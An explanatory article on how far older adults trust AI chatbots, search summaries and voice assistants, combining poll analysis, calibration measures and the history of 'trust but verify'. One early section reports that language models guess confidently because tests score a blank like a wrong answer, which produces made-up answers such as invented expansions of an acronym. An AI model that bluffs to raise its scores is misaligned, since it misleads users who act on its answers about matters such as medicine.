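# Older adults' trust in AI answers and the rule "trust but verify"

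## Trust, reliance and checking: the basic ideas

AI information tools are computer programs that write their own answers to questions. Older adults now ask them everyday questions about medicines, pensions and the news. Researchers want to know how much older adults believe the answers, whether they act on them, and how often they check another source first. A false answer usually reads like a true one, which is one reason people use the old phrase "trust but verify".

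The tools come in three main kinds. Chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, carry on a written conversation. AI search summaries are short texts that a search engine writes and shows on its results page; Google calls its version AI Overviews. Voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, answer spoken questions aloud. These kinds now overlap. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that most search engines now offer AI summaries, some of them above the links, and that chatbots run web searches before they reply.

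*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary search, by contrast, as a ranked list of links to existing pages, which range from forum posts to professionally vetted health information. Suppose a woman of 70 who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, wonders whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. She shouldn't without medical advice, because together the two drugs raise the risk of serious bleeding. A search might show her a hospital leaflet that warns against it and a forum post by a man who has done it for years without trouble. She can see who wrote each page, and the disagreement between them is itself a warning. An AI-composed answer gives her one paragraph in which the program has already settled the conflict. If the program got it wrong, the wording may not show it, and a spoken answer may not even include a link.

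### Why a fluent answer can be false

Modern AI information tools run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model learns to write fluently from this text, which has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model masters spelling because the same patterns recur constantly. It can't infer a stranger's birthday this way, but it can still complete the sentence "she was born on" with a grammatical date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate of the resulting errors in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

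Later training removes many of these errors. But most tests of language models give a blank the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing raises scores, as it does in a multiple-choice exam. OpenAI published results for two of its older models on one set of factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and got 26% wrong. o4-mini still had slightly more right answers, 24% against 22%, so it would have ranked higher on any test that counted only right answers. This kind of scoring leads to confident errors, which are false answers with no sign of doubt. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different made-up expansions.

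### What people say, what they do and what they look up

The usual definition of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They treat reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude and the attitude shapes an intention, but whether the person acts on that intention also depends on how much time they have and how much effort the act takes. So trust, they write, "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. A survey measures only stated trust, which is how far people say they trust AI information.

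The woman with the sore knee may well say in a survey that she does not trust chatbots. But when the chatbot tells her at eleven at night, with the pharmacy shut, that the two drugs are fine together, she takes the tablet. She relies on the answer completely despite her low stated trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, heard much the same from graduate students, one of whom called AI "terrible at math" but added that at 2 AM there was no other option. They interviewed only eight people, all fairly young computer scientists. Still, the students were drawn to a tool that is always available and doesn't make them feel stupid, and that attraction does not obviously depend on age.

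Suppose she trusts the chatbot because it has been right many times, but still reads the leaflet in the ibuprofen box. Her trust and her checking are compatible. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, looked for a trade-off between the two among 153 chatbot users, most of them frequent users, and found almost no correlation (r = .01). About 37% agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers, while 67% said they double-check before acting. More than half of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and the survey measured trust and checking with one question each, so the study could easily have missed a weak link, though probably not a strong one.

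Checking needs its own term partly because chatbot users can nearly always compare an answer with another source. Pyae observes that users of many earlier decision aids had no way to test the output at the moment of decision. Another reason is that a person's level of trust gives little guidance on when to check. Zhou and colleagues treat trust as a broad impression and reliance as a case-by-case judgment. In their experiment with 500 people, fuller warnings lowered trust without making people any surer when to rely on the AI.

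A useful definition of a check is a comparison with a source that does not depend on the answer. A medicine's leaflet or a pharmacist would qualify, but typing "are you sure?" into the same chatbot would not. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, define checking more broadly and include the use of people's own knowledge of the subject. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the most common habits people reported were looking online, reviewing the sources the chatbot provided and seeing what other internet users had said.

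Links supplied by a chatbot are a check only if the person opens the page and it supports the answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test by the start-up Oumi in which the linked pages failed to confirm 56% of the correct answers. Google says the study has "serious holes". A second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake, since both may have learned from much the same text. Yet in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting another AI tool was associated with more accurate answers, while ordinary web search was not, so even a partly independent source may help.

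Trust, reliance and checking each need a different kind of evidence. Pyae asked people whether they check, while Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the pages their participants visited. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) separately measured how often people's answers matched the AI's, how confident they were, and whether they searched the web or opened the links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations show what users type next but reveal little about their beliefs and later decisions. A headline about older people's "trust" in AI could be based on any of these kinds of evidence.

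### Calibrated trust

Whether people should trust a tool more depends on how good it is. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See called this distrust. For chatbots, Ryser and colleagues prefer the term undertrust because it draws attention to the benefits that over-cautious users miss.

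*Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (2026), a review of what older adults have told researchers, treats their distrust of technology as a position grounded in values and experience rather than a deficit to overcome. The term "undertrust" is compatible with this view as long as it means only a low estimate of reliability. For example, a man who thinks a chatbot is right nine times in ten, but refuses to use it because he would rather deal with his pharmacist, does not undertrust it.

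Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and functional specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the whole system. Both are hard to achieve with a chatbot because its good and bad answers appear in the same window in the same tone. For example, it may be excellent at explaining what warfarin is for and poor at judging whether a given dose suits someone with weak kidneys.

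Then there is the matter of stakes. One of the 192 people who answered Ryser and colleagues' survey wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70 to 80% for information that has to be correct. Strictly speaking this runs two things together. The odds that an answer is right do not fall because more hangs on it. What rises is how good the odds must be before it makes sense to act. If acting on a false answer costs *L* times what acting on a true one gains, acting pays only when the chance of its being right is above

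$$\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Kalai and colleagues use this arithmetic to work out when a language model should answer or abstain, and it applies equally to the person reading the answer. For a pub-quiz question, *L* might be 1, so any answer with better than even odds of being right is good enough. For a question about the risk of internal bleeding, *L* might be 99, and a tool that is right nine times in ten is far too unreliable to use alone. Even someone whose trust is perfectly calibrated should then check the answer or suspend judgment, leaving the question open until she has better grounds.

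### Two measures and an example

One way to measure calibration is to ask people how likely they think each answer is to be right, take the average, and compare it with how many were right:

$$\text{(a)}\quad \text{mean confidence} - \text{share correct}$$

A positive result means overconfidence, or overtrust if the answers came from a tool. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 90 students answered 30 reasoning questions without help. On average, they were 64% confident and got 47% right, a gap of 17 points.

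The other measure looks at behaviour and asks whether people can tell good answers from bad:

$$\text{(b)}\quad \text{rate of accepting right answers} - \text{rate of accepting wrong answers}$$

Perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers scores 100 points. Yazan and colleagues call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance, and both lower the score. A person who accepts an AI's answer but would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on the AI, so Jones and colleagues look at cases in which the person initially disagreed with it. People then switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that gives a score of 10.

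In an invented example of how the measures work, three people each ask a tool the same 100 questions, and it gets 90 right. A real tool might do about as well. Google's AI Overviews were right 91% of the time after an upgrade, according to a test by Oumi reported in the Miami Herald. For simplicity, each person is fully confident in every answer they accept and has no confidence in the rest.

| User | Right answers accepted, of 90 | Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | Measure (a) | Measure (b) |
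|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100 − 90 = +10 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 − 90 = −90 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Catches half the errors | 90 | 5 | 95 − 90 = +5 | 100 − 50 = 50 |

A user can score perfectly on measure (a) without catching any errors. If the user who accepts everything had put her confidence at a steady 90%, her gap would be zero, because she would be right about the tool on average. She would still accept all ten errors, since she would know that one answer in ten is false but not which one. This is Lee and See's problem of resolution, and measure (b) detects it.

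But (b) gives the same score, zero, to someone who accepts every answer and someone who rejects every answer, although the first ends up with 90 right answers and the second with none. It also leaves out the effort of checking, which is central to the arguments over "trust but verify". Someone who picked answers to check at random would have to check about 50 of them to find five errors.

### Who counts as an older adult

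Some studies of older adults begin at 50 and others at 65. The choice seems to be based more on institutions' age limits than on evidence about how people handle information. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, starts at 65 for most of its members, and 65 was long the customary retirement age, so pollsters often make "65 and over" their top band. AARP, an American organisation for older people, recruits from 50, and studies of health and work in later life often start around that age to follow people into retirement. Some samples match neither cutoff. For *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 "older adults" in China, aged 61 to 76, about health wearables.

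The age cut-off for "older adults" can alone make two studies' results differ. Suppose 60% of people aged 50 to 64 use a chatbot, and 30% of people aged 65 and over do. A study of people aged 50 and over, with equal numbers from each group, will report 45%, and a study of people aged 65 and over will report 30%. A careless reader will conclude that one study is wrong or that habits have changed. The cut-off also changes the comparison group. A woman of 58 is an older adult in the first study but may be in the younger comparison group in the second.

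The two groups also have different histories. Someone who is 50 in 2026 was about 17 when the World Wide Web opened to the public, while someone who is 80 was about 47. Many people in their fifties still have jobs and may first use AI tools at work. A difference between "older" and "younger" users can therefore reflect an age effect, which comes from growing older, or a cohort effect, which comes from when people grew up. A sample of people aged 50 to 90 contains a good deal of both.

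## What older adults say about trusting AI

Most of the evidence on older adults' stated trust comes from American opinion polls, and the results depend a good deal on the question. The two best-known figures come from the National Poll on Healthy Aging, the University of Michigan's regular survey of Americans aged 50 and over. In 2024, 74% said they would have very little or no trust in AI-generated health information. In 2025, 46% said they had very little or no trust in AI-generated information. The questions differ too much for these figures to establish whether older Americans' trust in AI grew.

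### The two Michigan polls

NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, carried out both surveys online and by phone. In February and March 2024, it interviewed 3,379 people aged 50 to 101 about health literacy. According to the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *Most older adults don't trust AI-generated health information*, the survey asked how much people would trust online health information if AI had generated it, so they could answer without ever having seen AI-generated information. In the same survey, more than 70% of those who had recently got health information in person rated doctors and pharmacists as very trustworthy.

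In February 2025 NORC interviewed 2,883 people aged 50 to 97 and asked how much they trusted AI-generated information in general. The National Poll on Healthy Aging reports that 4% trusted it a lot, 49% had some trust, 30% very little and 16% none. Unlike the earlier question, this one had no "if" and was not about health. Both changes should lower the share who express distrust, the second because people tend to want more reliable answers when a wrong one could make them ill.

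The other obvious explanation is that more people had used AI by 2025. Michigan's own figures allow a rough test of this. Overall trust is an average of the trust of users and non-users, weighted by the size of each group:

$$T = u\,T_1 + (1-u)\,T_0$$

Here *u* is the share of people who have used AI, *T*₁ the share of users who trust it and *T*₀ the share of non-users who do. In 2025, 55% had used AI, and 70% of users and 34% of non-users had at least some trust in it. That gives 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 34, or about 54%, which matches the poll. If nobody had used AI in 2024 and non-users had felt the same as they did a year later, 34% would have trusted it and 66% would have distrusted it, eight points short of the 74% who distrusted it in the first poll. Many older Americans already owned an Alexa in 2024, so growth in use explains much less of the change than this assumption implies. The rest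 comes from the wording, a real change of mind, or both, and only asking the same people both questions in one poll could separate them.

The 55% who had used AI in the Michigan poll included anyone who had spoken to Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant, as well as anyone who had typed to ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. About half of the sample (51%) had used a voice assistant in the past year. Only 30% had ever used AI to get information unrelated to health, 14% to get health information, and 11% to create text or images. The typical "AI user" in this poll may well have been someone who asks a smart speaker to play music. That person's trust in AI could be quite reasonable and still tell us little about how they would treat a chatbot's answer about warfarin.

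The poll's most lopsided result is that 92% want to know whether information comes from a person or from AI. Few people would disagree with that, so the figures on spotting mistakes are more informative. Half of the respondents were not confident that they could identify incorrect information from AI, and only 6% were very confident. Users were more confident than non-users (57% against 41%), although the poll did not test whether they were better at it. In the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *Older adults and AI*, poll director Jeffrey Kullgren points out that people in fair or poor health were less sure of spotting errors and also less trusting. They presumably have the most medical questions.

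### Use, confidence and outlook by age

Michigan's polls only include people aged 50 and over, so they can't be used to compare older adults with younger ones. From 17 to 23 February 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults of all ages. The table gives results from Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) as percentages of everyone in each age group.

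| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots, 2024 | 55 | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Use chatbots, 2026 | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use them daily | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Read AI search summaries | 72 | 68 | 59 | 38 |
| Extremely or very confident using chatbots | 31 | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| Expect AI to affect society negatively | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Not sure how AI will affect society | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 |

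Chatbot use among people aged 65 and over nearly doubled in eighteen months. In that time, Pew changed its question from "Have you ever used" a chatbot to "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped would count as a user under the old wording but probably not under the new, so the real rise may be somewhat larger than the table shows. News reports easily miss this distinction. *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026), from a local news site in New York State, reports that 51% of adults "had never used" a chatbot, but they had said only that they don't use one.

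The 6% figure for those who feel extremely or very confident covers everyone aged 65 and over, including the 77% who don't use chatbots. Among older users alone, it is about a quarter (6 out of 23). The same calculation for people under 30 gives just under half (31 out of 66). Young users are still more likely to be confident, but by a factor of less than two, compared with about five in the raw percentages.

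More people over 65 read AI search summaries than use chatbots. Many older adults therefore see AI answers mainly because a search engine puts them at the top of the page, and some may not recognise them. In the oldest group, 14% were not sure whether they read such summaries, twice the share among people under 30. Some of the 47% who said they don't read them may read them without noticing. This makes the demand for labels more compelling than the 92% figure does alone.

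Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group and are also the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society over the next 20 years. Using AI doesn't seem to be the cause of their pessimism, since in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 66% of daily users expected AI to make American society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it. A person's forecast for society is also a poor guide to whether she trusts AI's answers. She may expect AI to wreck the job market and still believe what it tells her about pensions.

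People aged 65 and over stand out more for uncertainty about AI's effect on society than for pessimism. In Pew's survey, 21% of them were unsure, compared with 13% of all adults. Lower awareness of AI accounts for perhaps a quarter of this difference. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on the survey, found that 8% of people who had heard a lot about AI were unsure, compared with 16% of those who had heard a little and 50% of those who had heard nothing. Among people aged 65 and over, these three groups make up 36%, 58% and 6%. If awareness were all that mattered, about 15% of people in this age group would be unsure.

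When asked how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, 29% of the oldest group were unsure. For an 82-year-old, that uncertainty may have less to do with AI than with the 20-year time frame.

### Why users trust AI more than non-users do

In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Half had some or a lot of trust. The share was 80% among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 73% among weekly users, 56% among occasional users and 20% among those who never used it. The 60-point gap between daily users and never-users is wider than the 36-point gap Michigan found between users and non-users, partly because Michigan put everyone who had ever used AI into one group.

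NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, and that familiarity builds confidence. That may be right, but NORC asked about trust in only one of its polls. The results of a single poll would look the same if experience had no effect on trust and people who thought AI unreliable avoided it. In Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), 45% of non-users said distrust of the information's accuracy was a major reason they didn't use chatbots, and another 30% called it a minor one.

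NORC found that 78% of Americans with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives and 61% trusted its information, compared with 50% and 41% of those with a high school education or less. Some of the gap in trust between users and non-users must therefore reflect differences in education. To find out how using AI affects trust, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they start using a chatbot, or give one to a random half of them.

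### Does trust fall with age?

A poll could find that older adults trust AI less than younger adults even if age had no effect on trust, because fewer older adults use AI. Suppose that, as in Michigan's sample, 70% of users and 34% of non-users trust AI, and that these rates are the same at every age. Pew found that 66% of people under 30 and 23% of people 65 and over use chatbots, so 58% of the younger group and 42% of the older group would trust AI, a gap of about 16 points. Michigan and Pew define use differently, so this calculation shows only the kind of gap to expect.

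In NORC's poll, the share of people with some or a lot of trust in AI was 55% at ages 18–29, 42% at 30–44, 55% at 45–59 and 50% at 60 and over. NORC attributes the dip at 30–44 to an "informed skepticism" among people old enough to remember earlier technology bubbles. That explanation is a guess, and chance alone may account for the dip. NORC reported a margin of error of 4.1 points for another poll of almost the same size, and a quarter of such a sample would have a margin of about 8 points. The figures fit a mild decline in trust with age, or none, but make a steep decline unlikely.

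These figures also leave open the possibility that older users trust AI more than young users do. Half of the people aged 60 and over in NORC's poll never used AI in their personal lives. If 20% of those non-users trusted it, like never-users in general, then about 80% of the older users must have trusted it for the group's average to be 50%. The same calculation gives 68% for users under 30. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that older users trust AI more, and there are no direct figures for them, but nothing in this poll suggests that they trust it less.

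Other surveys do find a decline. In *Older Adults’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice*, Cerino, Felts and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AgeLab analysed an online survey of 1,008 Americans aged 18 to 96 and found that mean trust fell with age. Among people aged 60 and over, 36.0% considered AI a valid source of advice and 34.7% did not trust it at all to give good advice. These results are preliminary, and the question differs from NORC's. A person may trust AI to know the rules on pensions but not want its advice on when to retire. Only 28.3% of this age group had ever used AI, so even if all of those users considered it a valid source, about 8% of the group must have done so without ever using it.

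Trust declines most steeply with age in a Polish survey. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, asked 1,044 adults to rate their trust in AI from 1 ("do not trust at all") to 5 ("fully trust"). The mean was 4.21 at ages 25–34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. The correlation with age was −0.76, and it was just as strong among the 880 people who had used AI for health questions, so non-users do not explain the lower average among older adults.

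There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The researchers recruited through Instagram, first from an account about AI and the workplace, then from others on topics such as fashion, travel and fitness. People aged 65 and over made up 4.6% of the sample, or about 48 people, compared with roughly a quarter of Polish adults. Older people who find an AI survey on Instagram are not typical of their age group. They probably like AI more than their peers do, which makes the 1.76 harder to explain. A correlation of −0.76 is also extremely strong for an attitude question. The team checked for duplicate responses and found one matching pair, but without timestamps or IP addresses it could not rule out people or programs answering more than once. Wójcik and colleagues say the results cannot be generalised to the Polish population.

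Few studies compare countries. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of people in the United States and elsewhere, found that older people and Americans had less trust in AI-written documents when no human helped produce them, but it covered only clinical trial paperwork. An American experiment that showed people actual AI answers, reported in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), instead found the lowest trust in the youngest group.

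Outside Poland, the polls are compatible with a modest decline in stated trust with age. Much of that decline could be because older people are less likely to use AI.

### Why people stay away

Most Americans over 65 don't use chatbots. In a February survey, which it analyzed again in October 2026, Pew asked 2,502 non-users of all ages about five possible reasons for not using them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of accuracy for 45% and not knowing how to use chatbots for 29%. Only 3% were seriously worried that others would judge them. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot within a year, and 40% said it was not at all likely.

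Pew did not break these reasons down by age, so its results could hide a large difference between younger adults who disapprove of chatbots and older adults who don't know how to use them. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, a blog post on whether non-users have refused AI or been left behind by it, cites a South Korean government survey of 50,750 people aged three and over that suggests this is a real concern. About half of all non-users of generative AI said they had no interest or no need, but about a quarter of non-users in their sixties, and a similar share of those aged 70 and over, said they didn't know how to use it. Unlike people who have chosen not to use AI because it doesn't interest them, these non-users might use it, and perhaps trust it, if somebody showed them how.

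Some older adults are uneasy about their own distrust of AI. In *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, a British study of older people with and without cognitive impairment, one participant who had never used generative AI said, "probably foolishly, I don't feel I can fully trust AI-generated tools". Participants generally agreed that the tools give relevant answers but were less sure how to phrase a question or when to use the tools.

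For *Human First, Machine Second* (2025), Brennan, Wu and colleagues held focus groups with 14 people aged 85 and over and collected questionnaires from 25. Few had much experience with AI, and they knew voice assistants best, but many were open to learning how AI might help them manage their health. They may be more curious than most people their age, since they had already joined a long-running MIT panel.

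### Health questions

Older adults express the most caution about AI when the subject is health, yet many of those who use AI ask it about health. An AARP survey of 1,031 Americans aged 50 and over, conducted from 12 to 16 February 2026, found that 41% of those who use AI had already asked it a health question and 62% expected to within a year.

Most of the difference between the 41% and the 14% in Michigan's poll a year earlier comes from their different denominators. Michigan's 14% is a share of everyone aged 50 and over, and works out at about a quarter of those who had ever used AI. Even a rise from a quarter to 41% is uncertain, since the two surveys may have defined AI users differently.

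Other polls do point to growth. In a NORC survey of 1,096 adults in October 2025, 27% had used AI for health information at least once (Burke-Garcia, 2025, *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*). About four in ten people aged 60 and over had not done so and did not plan to, but the same was true of more than three in ten people aged 18 to 45. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that monthly use of AI for health information rose from 17% of adults in 2024 to 29% in 2026, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), an ABC News story republished by the radio station KSYL.

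Need may explain part of the age difference. KFF (2026) found that many people, particularly younger ones, turn to AI because health care is expensive or hard to get. Most Americans over 65 have Medicare, and those who can see a doctor have less reason to try a chatbot, whatever they think of its accuracy. Consistent with this explanation, the NORC follow-up found slightly higher trust in AI among people who lack regular access to care.

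AARP describes a "critical gap between use and trust", citing the 69% of older adults who would not feel comfortable sharing personal health information or medical documents with an AI tool. But this is mostly a different kind of trust from what Michigan and NORC measured. As reasons, 61% cited fear that someone would share or sell their information without consent, and 58% cited not knowing how the AI system would use it. Someone may trust a chatbot to read a blood test correctly and still not want the company that owns it to have a copy. The most common reason, at 63%, was that people would rather have a doctor explain their health to them, which they could prefer even if the AI made no mistakes.

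Although the survey's respondents were generally wary of AI, some trusted it too readily. A third (34%) believed that if an AI tool claims to be "HIPAA compliant", meaning that it follows the American law on medical privacy, regulations will keep whatever they enter confidential. AARP says this is wrong.

Older AI users are less confident than younger ones that they can tell whether information from chatbots is true. In KFF's 2024 poll, 41% of AI users aged 50 and over were confident that they could, compared with 54% of those aged 18 to 49. Younger adults were again more confident than older ones in 2026. Because these are self-ratings, we can't tell from them whether younger adults are better at judging accuracy or older adults are more modest about their ability.

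Some of the wariness may be hard to reduce. About half of the adults in Burke-Garcia's survey said that clear sources would make them more confident in AI health information, but a third said that nothing would.

### What the polls cannot show

Many of the people in these polls have never used the AI they are rating. This is true of 77% of Pew's respondents aged 65 and over for chatbots, and of about 72% of the over-sixties in the MIT survey. Their opinions still matter, because an opinion formed from the news can decide whether someone tries a tool. But the finding that 46% of people over 50 have little or no trust in AI information combines the opinions of non-users with those of people who use a chatbot every day.

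"Some trust" is a vague answer. Someone who believes AI about recipes but never about medicines might choose it, and so might someone who thinks AI is right nine times in ten on every subject. None of the polls compares respondents' trust with how reliable the tools are, so the 46% is not by itself evidence that respondents trust AI too little.

They also don't show what people do with an answer. One in five of NORC's never-users had some or a lot of trust in AI information, even though they don't rely on it at all in their personal lives. The Polish survey came closer to measuring reliance because it included a question about a particular act. Of 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit, 144 said they had given up a visit because the AI's answer suggested they didn't need one. Such reliance could have consequences, but the figure depends on people's memory, and nobody knows how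 many of those visits were necessary.

People who answer polls may also differ from those who don't. Only 32% of the panel members NORC invited completed Michigan's 2025 survey. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts everyone who refused to join its panel or later left it, was 3%. Pollsters weight their results so that the sample resembles the population in age, education and other characteristics. This generally works well for elections, but less well when the subject is closely related to what makes people take part. A 78-year-old who regularly fills in online questionnaires is probably more at ease with computers than one who doesn't, and weighting can't correct for that unless the pollster has measured it. Pew and NORC both interview some people by phone, which helps. But Michigan's survey covers only households, so it leaves out people in nursing homes.

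## The rule "trust but verify" and the arguments about it

"Trust, but verify" translates a rhyming Russian saying, *doveryai, no proveryai*, which Ronald Reagan made famous in English during his arms talks with the Soviet Union. The advice suited those talks better than it suits one person using a chatbot at home.

### From *Pravda* to the missile treaty

Konstantin Dushenko, a Russian scholar of sayings, dates "trust but verify" as a set phrase to 1938, near the end of Stalin's Great Purge. Vladimir Dal's large nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs has nothing like it. Lenin's works don't contain it in this form, though English-language writers often credit him. In 1938 the phrase was a call for less suspicion. That January the Communist Party's Central Committee condemned local branches for persecuting members indiscriminately. In February *Pravda* wrote that only an enemy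 gained from "blind distrust" and urged officials to trust their staff and verify their work.

Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture, taught Reagan the proverb "trust but verify" in the 1980s. He used it so often that when he quoted it at the White House on 8 December 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting." They were about to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan's *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) follows the proverb immediately with a description of "the most stringent verification regime in history".

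That regime needed a new organisation, the On-Site Inspection Agency. Its director, Lajoie, explained in *The INF Treaty* that each country could list 200 approved inspectors and normally send no more than ten to a site. An American team had a military leader, a deputy who usually knew the Soviet Union well, two linguists, and specialists in the missiles the team expected to find. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the first team chiefs spoke Russian and had commanded small units. The inspectors could visit only the sites listed in the treaty documents, 117 of them on the Soviet side. They measured and weighed the missiles with American instruments, then sent their findings to Washington, where other people judged whether the Soviets had complied.

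Most of the missiles were large and easy to recognise, but those from a plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, were harder to tell apart. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25, and the second stages of the two missiles differed in size by no more than six inches. Thirty Americans therefore lived beside the plant and measured the rail cars that carried missiles out. They could look inside eight canisters a year and were about to install an X-ray machine.

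The treaty also allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years and 15 a year for the next five. According to figures in the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), each side had made 105 by June 1994, the full number allowed to that point, although both countries had destroyed the last of the missiles in May 1991.

Unlike Lajoie's inspectors, a woman of 70 who wants to check what a chatbot told her about warfarin and ibuprofen has no team, no list of what to inspect, and nobody in Washington to interpret what she finds. Her pharmacist is the closest she has to a trained inspector. But her task is easier in one way, because Lajoie's teams had to plan for deliberate cheating, such as a banned missile hidden inside the casing of a legal one. A chatbot's false answer about ibuprofen is usually an ordinary mistake, and the leaflet in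 the box will plainly contradict it.

### "Never trust, always verify"

Computer security specialists adopted Reagan's phrase and later rejected it. Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, argued that companies guarded the edge of their networks and trusted everyone inside. He cited Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker whose access to credit bureaus' systems let criminals steal about 30,000 identities. The thefts continued for two years after he left the job. Kindervag found that most security professionals "trust a lot but verify very little", because verifying is hard work. He proposed to "verify and never trust". The popular version is "never trust, always verify", which Kindervag (2025), in *Zero Trust at 15*, calls the core principle of zero trust. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* describes trust as a vulnerability.

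Kindervag's reading of the 1987 ceremony is doubtful. He takes the laughter in the transcript as a sign that both leaders knew there was no trust between them, but it follows Gorbachev's joking complaint that Reagan repeated the proverb at every meeting. Kindervag is more convincing when he observes that people who intend to trust and verify can easily end up only trusting, since trusting takes no effort.

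His slogan works for networks because, as he points out, software can do much of the checking. A computer can check every request in a fraction of a second, while a person may need ten minutes to check one answer. Someone who applied "never trust, always verify" to every chatbot answer would soon stop using chatbots. Network checks also confirm only who is asking and what they are allowed to see, so a fully authorised message can still be false.

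Chatbot makers have settled on a milder rule than Reagan's. The usual notice under the conversation says that the chatbot can make mistakes and that people should check important information. It doesn't tell people to trust the chatbot, and users have to work out which information is important and what would count as a check.

### Whether checking rules out trust

Kindervag worried that people who promise to verify will trust without verifying. A philosophical objection is that people who verify don't trust at all. Nguyen gives a good reason to think so in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. He writes that trusting a source of information in some domain means having "an attitude of not questioning" what it delivers there. The truster is disposed both to accept that information immediately and to dismiss questions about whether to accept it. An experienced climber who trusts her rope thinks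 about the climb without wondering whether the rope will hold. A walker in a muddy field full of gopher holes tests the ground before each step, so he relies on the ground when he steps on it but doesn't trust it. By this definition, someone who checks every answer a chatbot gives him doesn't trust the chatbot.

Nguyen thinks that people need trust because their attention is limited, and that trust saves effort "by removing checks". A person who looks everything up doesn't save that effort.

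Annette Baier, whose work shaped the modern philosophy of trust, thought that inspection could destroy trust, which she called "a fragile plant". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the idea with someone who trusts a driver to go straight home after work, then secretly follows the car all the way. The example is persuasive largely because the driver is a person, who would be hurt to find out. Many philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but not trust them, because machines have neither goodwill nor commitments. If they are right, checking a chatbot's answers cannot damage trust in it, because there was none to begin with.

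Nguyen rejects that view because he thinks people can trust ropes, phones and the ground. But his account leaves a lot of room for checking. He treats trust as a disposition, so it can survive an interruption. If a friend who knows everything about films gets one cast list obviously wrong, he can question that claim and still trust her about films in general. People can also ask general questions about a source they trust, like his imagined memory researcher, who studies how unreliable memory is but never doubts what she had for breakfast. Trust can come from testing too, as when nervous climbers learn to trust a rope by repeatedly jumping off the wall until falling bores them.

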